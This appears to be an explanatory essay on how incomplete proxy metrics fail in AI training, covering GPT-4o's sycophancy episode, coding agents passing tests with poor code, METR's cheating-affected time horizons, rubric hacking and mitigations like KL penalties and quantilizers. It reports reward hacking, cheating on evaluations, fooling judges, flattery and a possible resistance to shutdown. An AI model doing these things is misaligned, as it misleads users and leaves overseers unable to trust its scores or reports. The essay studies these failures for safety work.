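An incomplete feedback signal affected real users in April 2025. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

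OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, the combined reward was badly weighted as well as incomplete.

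Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan and it calls the plan brilliant. She may click thumbs-up at once, months before she loses her savings. The click reflects how she feels about the answer at that moment, but not whether it was honest or how it later affects her. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

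Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it offline on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the offline tests that informed the release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the old one. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which of two answers people prefer, and how they use the product. These measures had much the same gap as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

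Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had noticed something that the metrics didn't measure, but they had no measurement of it to compare with the trial results.

OpenAI's sycophantic model update is fairly good evidence that an omission can pass through both training and testing. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without that signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

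Whether the feedback itself had a structural error depends on what users meant by a thumbs-up. If they meant "I like this answer", then even perfect records of what people like would leave out what happens to them later. If they meant "this is a good answer", then a user who approved an answer because it was flattering made a mistake, which is a limit to supervision. OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which makes sense in either case.

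### Code that passes its tests

Coding agents, which write and edit software with little human help, are now the best place to look for what metrics omit. Programmers check code with automated tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. These tests are cheap and fast to run, and their results are hard to dispute, so developers use them to train and rank coding agents. But the tests don't show whether another programmer could read the code, whether the agent changed more than the task required, or how hard the code will be to extend.

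In one task from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), agents extend a small function that adds two numbers, over three steps, so that it works with more types of number. Of 23 combinations of agents and settings, 17 solved it by pasting in a separate copy of the function for each type. The code adds correctly and passes all the tests, but a programmer who later wants to change how the function works must find and edit every copy. The error is structural because running the tests again, or on more pairs of numbers, would never reveal the duplication.

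METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first compared test results with human review in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the tests on 38 percent (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand, including 4 that had passed the tests, and found none fit to merge as it stood.

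| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the code did its main job, but the other problems were about equally common whether or not the code passed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing pull requests. The original programmers had needed about 1.3 hours per task, so the agent had still done much of the work.

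The agent couldn't see the tests, and METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the original human solution online, so the gap appeared without any attempt to exploit the tests. But METR's own staff judged only four pull requests, using the standards of two unusually strict projects.

A larger comparison in March 2026 dealt with several of these weaknesses. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain three well-known open-source projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models. The pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. By METR's counts, 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, without knowing which solutions were by humans and which were by AI.

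The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human solutions, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a 34 percent approval rate would become a score of 50. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 points lower with maintainers than on automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed those tests.

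Only part of that gap comes from omission. The maintainers rejected some pull requests for poor code quality, which the tests don't measure. They rejected others because the code broke something else in the project or didn't fix the original problem. The tests are supposed to check for correct behavior, so in those cases they may have checked too little of it. These faults are closer to a limit to supervision than to an omission, because more tests could catch them.

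The gap doesn't show overoptimization either, because that would require the code to get worse by maintainers' standards as models get better at passing tests. In METR's sample, maintainers approved more work from newer models, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Approval may have risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR includes only models that led the field at their release. This would correspond to the early stages of the website example, when the proxy and the goal are both rising.

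METR also doesn't claim that the agents are unable to write acceptable code. They had one attempt each and got no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the figures don't describe the latest agents. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the most capable models still struggled when maintainers' standards counted towards the score. FrontierCode combines hidden tests with rubrics that maintainers wrote for each task, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

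### Does untidy code matter if AI agents maintain it?

Some of these rejections would matter less if people no longer had to read the code. In 2025, METR raised the possibility that AI agents might cope without tidy formatting or thorough documentation because they have better short-term memory than people and type faster, though it considered this somewhat unlikely. If they could, readability would no longer be part of the goal, and leaving it out of the tests would do no harm.

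*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares human and agent solutions to the same task, both of which pass the tests. An agent then makes the same change to each version. In some cases the change works on the human version but fails on the agent's. The clearest predictors of such failures were subtle differences in how the code checks its inputs and handles errors.

An agent did the later work here, so people's preferences about style can't explain the problem. The finding also suggests that adding a score for tidiness would miss part of what makes code easy to build on.

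This comparison and the copied function are stronger evidence of omission than METR's overall gap, because in both cases the original code does what its tests require. None of these studies shows that training on tests caused the poor quality. An agent might write code that is hard to maintain because it learned from human code with the same problem. To test whether training on tests is the cause, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tests for different lengths of time, then ask maintainers to review the code without knowing which copy wrote it. If training on tests lowers quality, maintainers should eventually approve less of the code as test scores rise.

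### One model with three time horizons

A model's 50 percent time horizon, METR's best-known measurement, is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In June 2026, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies that the task rules out. On its software tasks, METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup.

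| How METR scores cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior is the same in all three rows. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Scoring the attempts as failures could understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Scoring them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

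These figures are much weaker evidence for omission than the copied function is. The CoastRunners agent did hit the targets, and the copied functions do add numbers, but a system that interferes with the scoring makes the score false. That isn't a structural error, because measuring perfectly whether the model had solved each task would remove the problem. Using a forbidden strategy can be closer to an omission, if the score records whether the result is right but not whether the model followed the rules. The three estimates don't separate these two kinds of cheating.

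METR used other evidence, benchmark results shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The standard estimate of 11.3 hours also depends on METR having detected the cheating, because any successful cheating attempt it missed would have counted as a solved task.

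## Does adding more measures solve the problem?

When a metric does harm by leaving something out, the obvious repair is to add what is missing. A designer can add the missing attributes by hand, have a model learn the proxy from people's judgments, or revise the proxy as problems appear. All of these repairs need information that the original proxy lacked, and they are only as good as that information.

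### Right attributes, wrong weights

Suppose the goal's value is $2a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are attributes that compete for the same resources. The designer includes both but reverses the weights, so the proxy is $a + 2b$. How much harm this mistake does depends on the shape of the frontier. On a round frontier, where $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, each further unit of $b$ requires giving up more $a$ than the last, while on a straight one, where $a + b = 1$, it always requires giving up the same amount. The table shows how much of the best possible goal value is achieved by maximizing each proxy.

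| Proxy | Round frontier | Straight frontier |
|---|---|---|
| $a + 2b$ (weights reversed) | 80% | 50% |
| $b$ (omits $a$) | 45% | 50% |
| $a$ (omits $b$) | 89% | 100% |
| $a + b$ (equal weights) | 95% | 50% to 100% |

On the round frontier, $a + 2b$ is highest at about $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.89$. The goal's value there is 1.79, while the best possible is 2.24. On the straight frontier, the optimizer gives up all of $a$, and it would do so even if the proxy gave $b$ only slightly more weight than $a$.

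Adding $a$ to a proxy that contained only $b$ raises the result from 45 to 80 percent on the round frontier but does not change it on the straight one. On both frontiers, the proxy that omits $b$ beats the complete proxy with reversed weights. The number of attributes a proxy covers is therefore a poor way to judge it.

Neth mentions that a designer who doesn't know the right weights might use equal ones. Equal weights do well on the round frontier. On the straight frontier, they give every point the same score, so the result depends on luck.

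Cross and colleagues study what they call tradeoff proxies. Like the goal, a tradeoff proxy rises whenever any attribute rises, and it can disagree with the goal only about how much one attribute is worth relative to another. They prove that if the feasible set is bounded, then for any point on the frontier, however bad, some tradeoff proxy leads a sufficiently strong optimizer to a result no better than that point.

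In the website example, the worst point on the frontier has one attribute at 10 and the others at 0, so the goal's value is only 10. Optimizing the proxy that left out diversity and community well-being brought the goal to 14.14. A proxy that covers all four attributes can therefore do more harm than one that covers two.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant on a fixed budget. The agent has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and its proxy rises with both. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but lower satisfaction, and the owners want a compromise. Some proxies that rise with both measures still lead the agent to give up satisfaction completely.

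As an invented example of such a proxy, suppose meals $m$ and satisfaction $s$ have the circular frontier $m^2 + s^2 = 1$, and the proxy is $m + s^3/2$. Raising $s$ from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.0005 to the proxy through the second term but lowers $m$ by about 0.005, so the agent leaves satisfaction at 0. If the second term were $s/2$ instead, the agent would choose about $s = 0.45$. The extreme result requires a proxy that barely rises with the first improvements in satisfaction, which are probably the ones customers care about most. A designer who asked a few customers could avoid that mistake, though perhaps not a milder one.

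Covering every attribute does guarantee that a strong enough optimizer ends up on the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. The restaurant may serve bad food in order to serve more of it, but it won't lower quality without improving something else. An incomplete proxy doesn't guarantee this, because an optimizer can needlessly lower an unscored attribute without hurting its score. In the website example, full coverage also rules out the worst feasible state, in which all four attributes are at 0. Cross and colleagues find that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst state of all only if the feasible set has an unusual shape.

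### Learning the proxy from judgments

Someone who couldn't write down the right weights may still be able to say which of two answers is better. Her choice can reflect anything she notices, including things she wouldn't have thought to list, and it shows how much of one quality she will give up for another. A reward model trained on many such choices can therefore cover more qualities and weight them better. But the reward model also makes mistakes, and answers get worse when a language model is optimized too hard against it.

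A common response is to train several reward models and combine their scores, which is called using an ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and each reward model in the main comparison had 44 million. The five learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. In one version, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels because human judges often disagree at about that rate.

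They compared three ways to combine the scores. Suppose the five models score one answer 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all score another answer 3.

| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 3 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.52 | 3 |

The mean favors the first answer because one model greatly overrates it. The other two rules are more cautious and favor the second.

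When used to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, while the mean still overoptimized when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

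Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using preferences from real people. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each for every task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different language models scored the same 16 answers, they gave their top scores to different answers more than half the time, in both summarization and dialogue.

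An ensemble can use such disagreements to catch errors. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the original model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 percent of these comparisons. Those chosen by ensembles whose members shared a language model won 87.3 percent, and those chosen by ensembles built from five different language models won 90 percent.

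Even the more varied ensembles didn't prevent some kinds of reward hacking. About half the answers from an assistant trained to be helpful turned into lists, compared with 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. A model trained to write news summaries that were consistent with the source came to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

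### Why shared errors survive averaging

Let $G$ be an answer's true quality, and let model $i$ give it the score

$$M_i = G + c + e_i$$

where $c$ is an error that all the models share and $e_i$ is the model's own error. If these errors are independent, averaging $k$ models leaves an error with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{k}$$

If the shared error and each model's independent error both have a variance of 1, a single model has an error variance of 2. Averaging five models lowers it to 1.2, and averaging a thousand lowers it only to 1.001, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

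The cautious rules don't help with shared mistakes either, because they lower a score only when the models' scores differ. If all five models give a padded summary a 9, the mean and the lowest score are both 9, and the variance is 0.

Reward models often share errors because they learn from the same preferences. In the Reddit data, people slightly favored longer summaries, so every reward model could learn to score longer summaries higher. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimization then pushes the answers far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

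The news summaries left out numbers for a simpler reason. The reward covered only consistency with the source, not how much the reader learned, and a summary that gives no figures can't get one wrong. Five models that all measure consistency miss the same things as one. Neth argues more generally that a set of proxies can still miss attributes that nobody can measure. Ensembles therefore mainly help with limits to supervision. They can repair a structural error only if at least one member measures something the others don't.

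### What rubrics add

Developers now often use rubrics to measure more things. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For a question about a child's fever, the criteria might be that the answer mentions fluids, gives a dose by weight and lists the signs that the child needs a doctor.

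The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that models often exploit rewards because a single score compresses a complicated objective too much, and that written criteria leave fewer loopholes. But a rubric is still a proxy, and models can exploit it too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Yun He and colleagues that models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

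Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, using one of two judges that differed in accuracy. They then compared the judges' decisions with those of a panel of three much stronger models.

With the less accurate judge, the medical model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. The judge's most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. These are failures of supervision, and using the more accurate judge reduced them. With that judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent and didn't grow.

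The more accurate judge helped much less with the gaps in the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

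In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6 percent depended on avoiding something bad. Rubric writers can fairly easily list what an answer about fever should mention, but they can't list every way it might ramble or mislead. An answer could meet every criterion and then continue for three pages about rare diseases without losing a point.

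A second rubric may not reveal this problem. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the better judge kept improving throughout training. But about three quarters of the weight in those rubrics also goes to what an answer contains, so they may leave out the same things.

The panel's overall judgments are also a proxy, since its members are language models too and may dislike long answers more than patients do. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting, and they present the imbalance in the rubrics as a plausible but unproven explanation. The reversal is still large enough to show that passing a careful rubric is weak evidence of a good answer.

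### Can better weights rescue a rubric?

Sometimes a quality declines even though the rubric measures it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on rubrics for chat. Its total score kept rising while its score on the conciseness criteria fell. Most of the weight was on other criteria, and the model could meet more of those by writing more.

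They distinguish this imbalance from absence, where a rubric has no criterion for some quality, and try a repair for each. Both repairs start by sorting the criteria into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style. The table shows the average win rate on a chat benchmark over the last third of training.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 61.8% |
| Rubric as written | 67.4% |
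| Groups averaged equally | 64.8% |
| Groups rescaled, then averaged equally | 72.5% |
| Preference model alone | 77.1% |
| Rescaled groups plus the new information from the preference model | 79.6% |

Giving each group the same weight did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. If safety scores for eight answers run from 0.9 to 1 and style scores run from 0 to 1, the differences in an equal average come almost entirely from style. Xia and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that every group varies by the same amount across the answers to a prompt. The model then reached about the same total rubric score as before, but its answers were 13 percent shorter at the end of training. Its conciseness scores also stayed higher.

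They add a reward model trained on people's overall preferences and remove the part of its score that the rubric already explains, so that the remainder should reflect qualities the rubric left out. This combination worked best, although the preference model alone had already beaten every version of the rubric. The benchmark compares whole answers, which may favor a reward model trained on such comparisons. The preference model can also add only what its training data contain, including any preference for lists that the raters share.

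Even with the unmodified rubric, the model ended up better than it started, unlike in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test. Its win rate peaked at 70.8 percent and then fell, so hacking erased only part of the gain.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simpler repair, which is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't rely on any one criterion. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, ignoring half the criteria raised the win rate from 67.4 to 69.5 percent. Ignoring criteria at random makes the existing ones harder to exploit, but it can't add missing ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that act during training, and instead tries to repair the rubrics before training starts.

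### Changing the proxy as the world changes

A designer who can't include everything at once could include different things at different times. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work perfectly in their resource model, even if the proxy never contains more than two attributes. Their scheme has four steps:

1. Measure the sensitivity of every attribute in the present state. This is the utility gained per extra unit of resources, or $\frac{\partial u}{\partial s_i} \big/ \frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i}$.
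2. Build the proxy from the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, valuing them as the goal does.
3. Hold every other attribute fixed while the optimizer raises the proxy.
4. After a set time, measure again and write a new proxy.

Each round moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. Nothing else changes, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the goal. The process ends when all the sensitivities are equal and no trade can improve anything.

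On the website, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value, so the smallest attribute is always the most sensitive. In the table, the optimizer starts from the chronological feed and finishes each round before the proxy changes.

| Proxy | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| $A + C$ | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| $B + D$ | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
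| $A + B$ | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| $C + D$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Four simple proxies, used one after another, reach the best possible state. The third is $A + B$, which lowered the goal's value to 14.14 when the designers used only that proxy throughout. It does no harm here because diversity and community well-being stay fixed while the designers use it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a less demanding version, in which the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes but its other attributes may change. This still improves on the starting point if the optimizer wastes nothing, allows people to revise the proxy, and changes the world slowly compared with how often they revise it.

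### The cost of knowing what to change

Neth replies that the scheme requires the measurements that proxies are supposed to avoid. Any attribute may become the most or least sensitive, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. Calculating sensitivity also requires knowing how true utility responds to each attribute, and nobody can be sure of holding an attribute fixed without measuring it. Someone who could do all this would have little reason to use a proxy. Neth adds that the proof relies on compactness, a condition he rejects. He still accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent it from failing.

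His objection rules out the full scheme, but occasional measurement takes less time than constant measurement. The education ministry would need 300,000 hours to interview every pupil about reading, but only 1,000 hours to interview a sample of 2,000 pupils. If the sample showed that the desire to read was collapsing, the ministry could change what it rewards. Schools would also have less reason to coach pupils for the interview, since few pupils would have one and it wouldn't affect the school's budget.

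However, the sample would not let the ministry hold anything fixed. It could show that reading for pleasure had fallen across the country, but not which schools had stopped encouraging it. The sample also helps only with attributes someone thought to ask about.

### When revision leads to proxy inflation

Revising a proxy can also make it worse if the designer only demands higher scores, as in proxy inflation. Suppose the pass mark on the ministry's test is 60. Each year, schools find new tricks that add 5 points to a pupil's score without teaching them anything, and the ministry raises the pass mark by 5, so after three years it is 75. A pupil who would have scored 60 without the tricks now scores 75 and passes, while a pupil who knows more but whose school doesn't use the tricks still scores 65 and now fails. If most schools use them, the pass rate may barely change, but the test has become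 a worse measure of who has learned the material, and schools that ignored the tricks now have to adopt them.

A useful revision changes what the proxy measures, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time and later added viewers' ratings. Raising the pass mark doesn't do this, because the content of the test stays the same. The ministry could instead replace its familiar passages with new kinds of text, which would make the old tricks less useful until schools learned the new format.

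How long such a revision lasts depends on how fast the optimizer adapts. A new test might work well for several years. But in Xia and colleagues' experiments, rubric hacking typically appeared in the last third of a 600-step training run, so a developer who waited until the end of the run to revise the rubric would be too late.

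## Does optimizing less hard solve the problem?

Designers often lack the information they need to add measures, but they could keep an incomplete proxy and optimize it less hard. In the website example, optimizing $A + B$ caused no harm when a small team stopped at a proxy value of 10. A fixed wage has a similar effect on workers because it doesn't reward them for doing more of the measured task. AI developers can stop training early, penalize a system for straying from behavior they trust, have it choose at random among good options, or restrict its side effects. With all four methods, developers give up some possible gains and need some knowledge they may not have.

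### Stopping when things get worse

Neth calls a simple version of this "chill optimization". A designer builds the best proxy she can and starts optimizing it. When true utility begins to fall, she stops, looks for a better proxy and tries again. She doesn't have to measure every attribute or know how much each one matters, but she must be able to tell whether true utility is rising or falling.

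Even that can be difficult, because harm may take time to appear. Suppose the website's optimizer moves through the six states in the earlier table, one per month, and the designers learn the goal's value two months late. The goal's value first falls in the fourth month, from 20 to 18.81. The designers learn this in the sixth month, when the optimizer has already reached the last state and the value is 14.14.

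Neth notes that progress toward the goal can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, so the designer has to work out what caused the change. Officials may have legal or institutional reasons to keep using a failing metric. An AI system might also resist being switched off. Neth thinks preventing such resistance is still easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

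*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule for when to stop optimizing that doesn't require measuring the true goal. It describes a policy, an agent's rule for choosing actions, by how often the agent takes each action in each state. This makes every policy a point in a space and every reward function a direction in it. The angle between two directions shows how much the reward functions disagree. If the angle is zero, both rank all policies the same way.

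The designer must supply an upper limit, $\theta$, on the angle between the proxy and the goal. At first, training can move straight in the proxy's direction. Later it runs into the limits of what is possible and has to turn. If it is now moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, its angle to the goal could be as large as $\varphi + \theta$. Once that exceeds 90 degrees, the next step might lower the goal. This happens when

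$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{size of the proxy reward}$$

so the designer stops there. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, she stops when each step raises the proxy by less than half as much as a step straight in its direction would.

The same geometry applies to the website, where the angle between $A + B$ and $A + B + C + D$ is 45 degrees. The table shows where the designers would stop if they assumed different angles.

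| Assumed angle | $C$ and $D$ (each) at the stop | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 6 | 19.48 |
| 45° (correct) | 5 | 20 |
| 30° | 3.54 | 19.32 |
| 10° | 1.23 | 16.38 |

With the correct angle, the rule stops exactly at the best state. If designers are too confident in their proxy and assume an angle of 10 degrees, they end up below the initial 18.

The rule can also stop much too early, because it has to be safe for every goal within the assumed angle. Suppose the owners cared only about revenue, $A$. The angle would again be 45 degrees, so the rule would stop with revenue at 5, although continuing would raise it to 7.07.

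Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But using the rule meant losing, on average, between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. They therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

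These experiments used the correct angle, which the researchers could calculate because they had written both rewards. The researchers suggest that a designer could estimate the angle from expert judgments of the true reward. That would be hard for the education ministry, because the angle between test scores and education depends on how much the untested attributes matter.

### Staying close to trusted behavior

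A developer can also start from a policy that already behaves acceptably and penalize changes to it. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually do this by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the new and original models' answers. The best policy under such a penalty has the same form as the optimizer in Cross and colleagues' model, and a stronger penalty means less optimizing power.

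*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the trusted policy. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward in the situations the trusted policy encounters, and a policy optimized for the proxy must earn a lower true reward than the trusted policy. An improvement that is smaller than hoped therefore doesn't count as hacking, and neither does the failure of a measure that was never related to the goal.

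They also prove how much the true reward must improve. Let $r$ be the correlation, and measure both gains over the trusted policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy has moved. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1.6 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain required a larger move, with a $\chi^2$ of 9, the lower bound is $-0.25$, so the true reward may have fallen. To use the formula, a designer needs to know the correlation only for behavior she can already observe.

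The usual penalty compares the actions that the two policies choose in each state, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty compares how often the policies reach each state and take each action there. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one looks almost identical to it at each step, but the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

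The other difference is how heavily each penalty weighs rare behavior. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times more common a behavior has become, while $\chi^2$ averages the multiple itself. If a behavior becomes a million times as common instead of a thousand times, its contribution per occurrence to the KL average only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, but its contribution to $\chi^2$ grows a thousandfold. A KL penalty is especially weak when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, because the gain in proxy score from an extreme output can then far exceed the penalty for making that output more common.

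Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments. Three are versions of the traffic, COVID and insulin simulations that Pan and his co-authors used, except that the insulin proxy now emphasizes cost and the true reward is health. In the fourth, a chatbot learns from a small reward model, and a larger one supplies the true reward. In the last, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because every tomato looks watered from there. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

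| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
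| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy was worse than the trusted one. The usual KL penalty prevented most of that harm but brought no clear improvement in the COVID and insulin simulations. The $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions improved on the trusted policy in every case. In the insulin simulation, a KL penalty on states and actions did almost as well, at −48.9, so most of the gain there came from comparing states. For the chatbot, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions because it gives only one answer. The two penalties tested on the chatbot also produced similar results. Comparing states should matter more for agents that take many steps.

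Training with the $\chi^2$ penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 11 percent in the COVID simulation, where the proxy leaves out political cost. One simulation can't show whether omissions generally reduce the improvement this much.

The figures also overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. However, the $\chi^2$ penalty and the penalties on states tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which makes a bad choice less likely.

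### Choosing at random from the best options

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks one of many good options instead of the best one. Cross and colleagues think their results on catastrophic proxies favor such designs over relying only on checks before deployment. The formal definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) amounts to the following steps:

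1. Choose a trusted distribution $P$ over options, such as the plans that competent people might produce.
2. Rank the options by their proxy scores.
3. Keep the best-scoring options that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under $P$.

Let $T$ be the set of options the system keeps, so that $P(T) = q$, and let $E$ be any set of options, such as those that lead to a disaster. The probability that the quantilizer picks one of them is

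$$Q(E) = \frac{P(E \cap T)}{P(T)} \leq \frac{P(E)}{q}$$

because the part of $E$ inside $T$ can't be more probable than the whole of $E$. Nothing therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If one trusted plan in a million leads to disaster and $q$ is 0.01, the risk is at most one in 10,000. It reaches that level only if every disastrous plan scores in the top 1 percent.

The designer doesn't need to know what the proxy leaves out, because the bound holds for every kind of harm. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee. A disastrous answer has only $n$ chances to appear, so choosing the best of 100 answers makes a disastrous one at most 100 times as likely as it would be with a single sampled answer.

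A limit on divergence protects much less against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 from the trusted distribution and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 99. The table shows the highest probability another policy could give the one-in-a-million disaster without exceeding those figures.

| Limit | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ | 0.01% |
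| $\chi^2$ divergence of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 38% |

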